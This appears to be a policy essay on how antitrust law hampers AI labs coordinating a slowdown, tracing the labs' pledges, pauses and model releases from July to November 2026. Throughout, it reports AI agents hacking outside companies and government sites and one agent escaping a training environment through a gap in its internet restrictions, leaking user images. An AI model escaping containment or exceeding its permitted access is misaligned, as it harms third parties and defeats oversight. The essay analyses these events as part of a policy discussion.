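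This view is convincing for warnings, testing and carefully designed standards, but it does not solve the problem of a lab that would slow down only if its rivals had to do the same. Some opponents of an exemption would answer that private companies should not make such a decision, and that Congress should impose any limit that is needed. That is reasonable, but it leaves the labs without a joint limit until Congress acts.

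### How the law changes negotiation

Felstead points out that the features that make a pause work, such as commitments, notification, checks and penalties, are also evidence that competitors made an agreement. The law therefore interferes most in a prisoner's dilemma, where labs need penalties. In an assurance game, they may reach the better result through separate decisions.

The risk of a lawsuit can also change the labs' incentives. In the assurance game used earlier, two careful labs get 3 each and the belief threshold is one half. If a joint pause brings each lab an expected legal cost of 0.5, each gets only 2.5 and the threshold rises to two thirds. If the cost is 1, being careful is never the better choice, and it is equally good only if a lab is certain that its rival will be careful too.

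A lab also cannot count on a court to enforce a pacing contract, because judges will generally refuse to do so if the contract is illegal. A secret agreement would be especially fragile, because the Justice Department can spare the first member of a criminal cartel that confesses from prosecution. A lab that wanted to leave could report its partners and let them be prosecuted, and their executives could face up to ten years in prison.

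Legal caution makes it harder for a lab to judge a rival by whether it agrees to talk. Suppose lab A puts the probability that lab B is careful at 0.4 and invites B to private talks. If 20% of careful labs and 80% of fast ones would refuse, a refusal lowers A's estimate to 0.14. If legal advice raises the share of careful labs that would refuse to 60%, a refusal lowers the estimate only to 0.33. B can also cite legal risk as its reason for refusing, and A can't check whether that is the real reason.

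These rules push labs towards public statements. A public announcement can serve customers, staff and regulators, but a lab would struggle to give an innocent reason for telling only a competitor when its next model will be ready. A public offer can still be illegal. In 2004 the head of Valassis, which printed newspaper advertising inserts, told investors on a call how the company would raise prices if its only competitor stopped taking its customers. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, although the competitor had not accepted, and Valassis settled in 2006. A lab that publicly offers to pause for 30 days if OpenAI does the same takes a similar risk.

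The safer method is for one lab to act and for others to decide separately whether to follow. For example, lab A could announce a 30-day delay because its own tests found a problem. Lab B could read the announcement, repeat the tests on its own model and delay that model too. Neither has promised the other anything, and each has a reason to delay even if the other does not. The drawback is that A cannot ask B for a promise in return.

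Labs can discuss pace more openly when they petition the government together. If they are drafting a bill, they can argue over how high a threshold should be or how long a waiting period should last, and each can learn which terms the others would accept. The discussion has to remain part of a genuine request to the government, and each lab must keep deciding its own pace in the meantime.

### Steps for a lab's lawyers

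A lawyer advising a lab could take the following steps, in this order:

1. Ask whether the lab can get most of the benefit by acting alone. If it can, record its own reasons before any rival responds, and do not clear the decision with competitors.
2. Announce the decision publicly. Explain the safety reasons and how long the measure will last, but do not suggest terms to rivals or make the decision depend on them.
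3. If the lab needs information from competitors, write a list of permitted subjects. Keep out prices, customers, release dates, training plans and the scores of unreleased models. A lawyer should attend every meeting and end any discussion that goes beyond the list.
4. Give sensitive material to an independent body that reports only what safety requires, such as a pass or a fail. Let smaller firms join on fair terms, and leave every lab free to exceed the common standard.
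5. For joint research or testing, notify both agencies within 90 days of signing to limit damages under the research act.
6. Take a specific written proposal to the Justice Department before starting anything that could affect when models appear. Consider state and European law separately, because a favourable letter covers neither.
7. If the lab wants a binding limit on pace, ask Congress for a law or the administration for a Defense Production Act agreement. Do not put the limit into effect with rivals while waiting for an answer.

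## What the labs offered one another from July to November 2026

In the second half of 2026, the labs made most of their offers to one another through public statements and steps each company took alone, because private talks about pace could lead to a lawsuit. Rivals had to judge each move by what the company committed to and how much it gave up.

### Two requests for a brake

In June, Anthropic proposed that frontier developers build a coordinated, verifiable way to slow down or pause, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. Developers would use it if AI began to improve itself faster than society could manage the consequences. In February, Anthropic had withdrawn its own promise to pause. Tech Trenches interprets the June proposal as a pledge to slow down only if every rival did the same, and therefore as a pledge "that never has to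 be kept".

OpenAI asked for something similar around the same time. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reports that Altman and Pachocki called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary. They also backed away from OpenAI's goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and instead described people and machines working in "tandem".

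Neither request bound the company making it, so rivals learned little about either company's intentions. They did learn that both were willing to say in public that a slowdown might become necessary.

### An incident and a letter

On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for AI developers. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion a week earlier, so the announcement was weaker evidence of OpenAI's honesty than it would have been if OpenAI could have kept the intrusion secret.

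Other labs soon reported incidents of their own, which KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists by date. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its test runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organisations. On 5 August, Meta said that its Muse model had attacked another company during a security test. Google disclosed on 18 September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Anthropic's disclosure should have reassured rivals more than Google's, because Anthropic looked for its own failures and published them within days.

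The employee letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July. Nolan reported that it asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that ever became necessary. A copy saved that day lists 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The table compares the number of signatories from each company with its workforce in July.

| Employer | Signatories | Share of workforce |
|---|---|---|
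| Anthropic | 533 | 9.6% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.2% |
| Google | 191 | At most 1.9% of Google DeepMind |
| Meta | 62 | – |

Leaders of both Anthropic and OpenAI supported the letter in some form. OpenAI's Pachocki signed it, and Anthropic's Amodei later used its title for his own essays and linked to it. The signatories did not ask their employers for an immediate slowdown, so the letter did not commit any company to anything.

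The letter could still affect how a lab judged the risks of a pause. A lab that stops training may lose researchers who want to work on the newest models. The letter suggests that many of them, at least at Anthropic, would accept a slower pace if other labs slowed too. But nearly half of the signatories worked at Anthropic, so OpenAI's managers could not be nearly as sure of their own staff. Almost a quarter of the signatories withheld their names, which suggests that some thought signing was risky.

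By mid-August the frontier seemed quieter. Siegler compared the labs to racing drivers under a yellow flag, who must slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake. He acknowledged that the comparison was imperfect because the labs had no formal agreement. They may have been holding back for their own reasons rather than for one another's sake. The White House was planning to vet frontier models before release, and OpenAI had paused some of its work because of the July attack and concern about the cyber capabilities of its Astra model. A lab that saw its rivals slow down in August could not tell how long the slowdown would last.

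### Nine hours in September

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He warned that within six to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He wrote that pacing did not mean halting training, but giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outsiders enough time to confirm it. His plan had three steps:

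1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, whether or not its rivals followed. It also called on governments to require its rivals to do the same.

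The heads of three rival labs replied the same day. Berkowitz (2026) gives the times in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. The last column includes Altman's promise about evaluators, which Huamani and Chan reported.

| Leader | Time (US Eastern) | What he wrote | What he promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10:00 | The essay | To admit embedded evaluators |
| Elon Musk, xAI | About 11:00 | "Dario is right" | Nothing |
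| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 12:30 | That he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" | To admit embedded evaluators too |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | 19:00 | That "the direction is correct" but the details needed work | Nothing |

Only Altman's reply gave rivals something they could check later. He matched the step that would slow a lab least and, like Amodei, left limits on progress for the future. Musk promised nothing, but his reply was the most surprising because he had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Support can be more informative when it comes from a habitual critic. Hassabis left Google free to reject any particular version of the plan.

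The same day, Altman explained OpenAI's decision not to list its shares in 2026 by saying it could do its safety work better as a private company. By waiting, OpenAI gave up money it could have raised from the public, but it also avoided the financial disclosures that listed companies must make.

Amodei limited his proposal, writing that democracies could not slow down by more than their companies' lead over Chinese ones without creating a security risk. A rival could therefore expect Anthropic to speed up again if Chinese developers got close, whatever the American labs had agreed.

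That night David Sacks, the White House adviser, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, the essay was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

The companies took time to turn their shared promise into contracts. Anthropic described its arrangements with evaluators 33 days after the essay, and OpenAI announced its own after 65 days. Neither gave evaluators everything that "employee-like access" suggests, but both admitted them, so a rival would have been wrong to treat the September promises as empty.

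### OpenAI's pauses and the White House Accord

OpenAI stopped work again later in September, pausing training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a closed training environment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). According to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, the agent had used a gap in its internet restrictions to reach a public chatbot service, which led to a leak of users' images. Other OpenAI agents had gained unauthorised access to government websites.

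On 28 September, OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. According to KTVU, the company said it had to weigh the model's greater ability against its unauthorised behaviour.

These were the largest sacrifices any lab made during the episode, and they gave OpenAI's rivals time to catch up or extend their lead. But they were weak evidence that OpenAI would slow down to help other labs slow down too. A company whose agents keep escaping has to stop and repair its safeguards even if it intends to go as fast as it safely can. Rivals could more reasonably infer that, after its accidents, OpenAI saw going fast as harmful to itself.

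The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. NDTV Profit reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with Trump, and that it covered internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei wrote in his second essay that the accord called for industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators.

The accord was the only commitment that Meta and xAI made jointly with the other labs in these months. A company would have gained little by refusing the president's invitation to sign, so signing did not distinguish careful labs from fast ones. The accord set no limit on pace, but it gave rivals a public standard to cite if a signatory later refused to let auditors in.

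### New models in October and November

The labs continued to release stronger models throughout the autumn.

| Date | Lab | Model | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 September | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | Ten days after Amodei's first essay |
| 1 October | Google | Gemini 4 Argon | Two days after the White House Accord |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 | Ten days before Anthropic listed its shares |
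| 17 November | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | 50 days after OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 18 November | Google | Gemini 4 Neon | One day after OpenAI's release |

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls Astra the company's "new frontier model". Google announced Gemini 4 Neon the next day (Kavukcuoglu 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*). Neon was the fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks, and it replaced Argon after less than two months, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. Tech Trenches lists the dates of Anthropic's releases.

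Competition to sell these models did not ease. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. OpenAI also charged 20% less for the new Astra than for GPT-6 Astra. A rival that loses customers to a cheaper model has more reason to rush its own model to release.

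Altman had publicly agreed with Amodei that AI development should slow down, and the safety rating of OpenAI's new model was in tension with that position. Amodei had given self-improving AI as one of his two reasons for slowing down. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was OpenAI's first public model rated "High" for AI self-improvement, its ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI responded with more monitoring and stricter filters.

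A release is a weak sign of how fast a lab is working. A model that goes on sale in November may have finished its main training months earlier, so a company can release it while keeping a promise to train the next one more slowly. GPT-6.2 Astra's published test results show that OpenAI was evaluating frontier models again by mid-November, but not whether it had fully resumed training. At the end of the month, Webtekno still described the status of the September pause as unclear.

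Anthropic was also delaying the general release of some newer models until it could detect misuse better, Tech Trenches reports. Amodei had written in October that an earlier delay to Mythos, from February to June, probably lost Anthropic much of a lead of several months. TVN24's *Anthropic wstrzymuje premiery nowych modeli AI* reports that he later acknowledged that holding back models had led to "costly delays". Because customers never saw the withheld models, rivals could not count them as easily as the ones Anthropic released.

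### The statements of 30 November

Amodei's second essay proposed five principles for a US law:

1. Companies assess the risks of a model before they train it or use it internally, as well as before they release it, and report serious incidents publicly.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and a regulator may block the dangerous ones.
3. Embedded evaluators check each company's practices from inside.
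4. A speed limit prevents AI from fully taking over its own improvement.
5. Further rules govern the pace of frontier development as a whole.

The essay also described steps Anthropic had taken without a law requiring them. Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Lotz reports that Amodei said the company would wait longer if necessary, and UA.News adds that the decision would depend on progress with security. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports that the company had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The staff moving to safety work included some senior technical leaders.

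Amodei said the number of security problems was typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry. If so, rivals had reason to look for similar weaknesses in their own systems. The number also made Anthropic's delay more plausible, since a company with so many newly found problems to fix could use the time.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quoted the passage. One commenter doubted the delay, asking whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and be moving on to later training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

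Outside confirmation would make an announced delay much more convincing to rivals. Suppose a rival puts the probability that Anthropic is careful at 0.4. If 60% of careful labs and 40% of fast ones would announce a delay that nobody could check, the announcement raises the estimate to 0.5, the threshold used earlier. If evaluators confirmed the original schedule and the lost weeks, and 60% of careful labs but only 20% of fast ones would really give up that much time, the estimate would rise to 0.67.

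Altman and Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future* a few hours after Amodei's essay. They proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but labs would have to prove their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. OpenAI said developers "must continue to compete commercially and nationally" while they worked on common standards. It also said it wanted many companies to succeed rather than one winning outright. If rivals believe this, they have less reason to fear what OpenAI would do with a lead.

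The statement did not mention Anthropic, offer to match its six-week delay, or propose a regulator. The sacrifices it cited, the September pause and the publication of OpenAI's perplexity scores, had already happened. In September, Altman had matched a specific promise, but in November OpenAI responded to Anthropic's sacrifice with a separate proposal. The lawsuit over the September replies may have made both companies more wary of appearing to respond to each other.

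Relations between OpenAI and Anthropic had also worsened in the week before. Axios reported on 25 November that top AI executives objected to the view, which they said was common inside Anthropic, that people should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz argued that such criticism usually came from OpenAI. In its statement, OpenAI said that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control, and that every lab should be willing to commit to the same. Anthropic could have read this as an invitation to make the same commitment or as an accusation.

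Hassabis endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. Google DeepMind did not announce a delay of its own alongside this endorsement. Axios' account of that day's statements includes none from Meta or xAI. Axios also reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft said there was "no path forward without regulation".

By early December, Amodei's first essay had led to no new law, but the labs had cooperated much faster on a narrower problem, encryption. On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards, although the attack needed an impractical amount of computing power. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reports that within days, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and four other companies jointly urged a rapid move to encryption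 that can withstand quantum computers. Signing the statement didn't require any of them to slow down, and the US government was asking for the same move.

### Words and acts compared

The table sets each lab's main pledges beside what it did.

| Lab | Pledge | Costly act | Outside confirmation | Contrary act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Embedded evaluators and a 14-day wait before using new models to improve later ones | Delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, moved staff and held back some models | METR works inside the company, but the original training schedule is not public | Released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
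| OpenAI | Embedded evaluators, and shared limits if other labs agree | Paused work in August and September and halted GPT-6.1 Astra | Evaluators studied the July incident, but do not check whether OpenAI keeps its commitments | Released GPT-6.2 Astra despite its "High" self-improvement rating, and cut the price |
| Google DeepMind | Support for Amodei's direction and for a global pact | None known | None known | Released four Gemini 4 models in about seven weeks |
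| Meta | The White House Accord | Delayed a Muse model | None known | Rejected industry-wide coordination |
| xAI | Musk's support for Amodei, and the White House Accord | None known | None known | None known |

Anthropic and OpenAI were the only labs that made a specific promise and were also known to have given something up. Neither company's sacrifice depended on what the other did, so the labs reached no agreement in which one slowed down in return for another doing the same.

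### Did the labs come to trust one another?

If trust had grown, each lab should have become more willing to take a risk that its rivals could exploit. Altman's promise on evaluators and the talks about a common standards body fit this prediction, but the November statements fit it poorly. OpenAI complained that it still did not know whether other labs had comparable standards, and neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind offered to join Anthropic's delay. Growing trust also does little to explain why the companies released competing models one day apart.

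Anthropic's delay does not require much trust in rivals. In the discussion of StanislavKrym's post, a commenter suggested that Anthropic might think AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it and 60% if someone else does. Suppose it also thinks it has a 50% chance of being first, which makes the overall chance of a good result 70%. If a delay lowers its chance of being first to 40%, the overall chance falls to 68%, unless the extra time makes its own AI safer. The delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of Anthropic's own AI going well from 80% to at least 85%. A lab with a low opinion of its rivals could therefore accept a short delay and still refuse to stop.

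### Or did each react to its own incidents?

OpenAI's restraint has closely followed its accidents. It paused after the July attack and again after the September escape, and halted GPT-6.1 Astra because of unauthorised behaviour. Anthropic's search for incidents also began after OpenAI's announcement. If recent accidents explain the labs' restraint, it could end once a lab thinks it has fixed the problem.

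But accidents alone do not explain why labs with similar incidents behaved so differently. Gemini broke into three companies, and Google then released models more often than its rivals. According to Amodei, Anthropic's delay did not follow an incident at Anthropic, though he may have been reacting to OpenAI's. The replies of 12 September are also hard to explain as separate reactions, since Musk, Altman and Hassabis were all plainly answering Amodei.

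### Or were they positioning themselves?

The timing of the statements supports a less generous explanation, that they served political and commercial interests. The September essay appeared 52 days before the US midterm elections, when legislators had begun to think that restricting AI could win them votes. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Anthropic was also preparing to go public. TVN24 reports that on its first day of trading, the company's value reached $2 trillion before settling at around $1.3 trillion. Amodei's second essay appeared 11 days after the listing.

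Anthropic's public and private positions on state laws also differed. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought that Anthropic's leaked draft bill would override so much state law that it was not clearly better than no bill. Amodei wrote a month later that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling". He may have changed his mind in response to such criticism, or been offering the public more than his company would support in negotiations.

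Positioning is weakest as an explanation for the acts that could hurt a lab's own business. OpenAI postponed its share sale and halted a model it could have sold. In October, Anthropic disclosed its delay to investors as a risk, in a document that warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A company trying only to impress the stock market would have had little reason to write that before its listing. Amodei also asked for a regulator that could block Anthropic's own models, although he could expect such a law to be unlikely while Trump opposed one.

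OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work without waiting for the government, though only for weeks, and OpenAI did so after accidents. Sacks may not have expected this result from his test. He still called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture.

Anthropic plans to begin pretraining in January, and its next decision could help distinguish the three explanations. If it waits longer because its security is not ready, and evaluators can confirm that reason, positioning for the share sale becomes a less likely explanation. If OpenAI or Google DeepMind then delays its own training run without having had an accident, that would be better evidence of growing trust than any statement the labs made in 2026.
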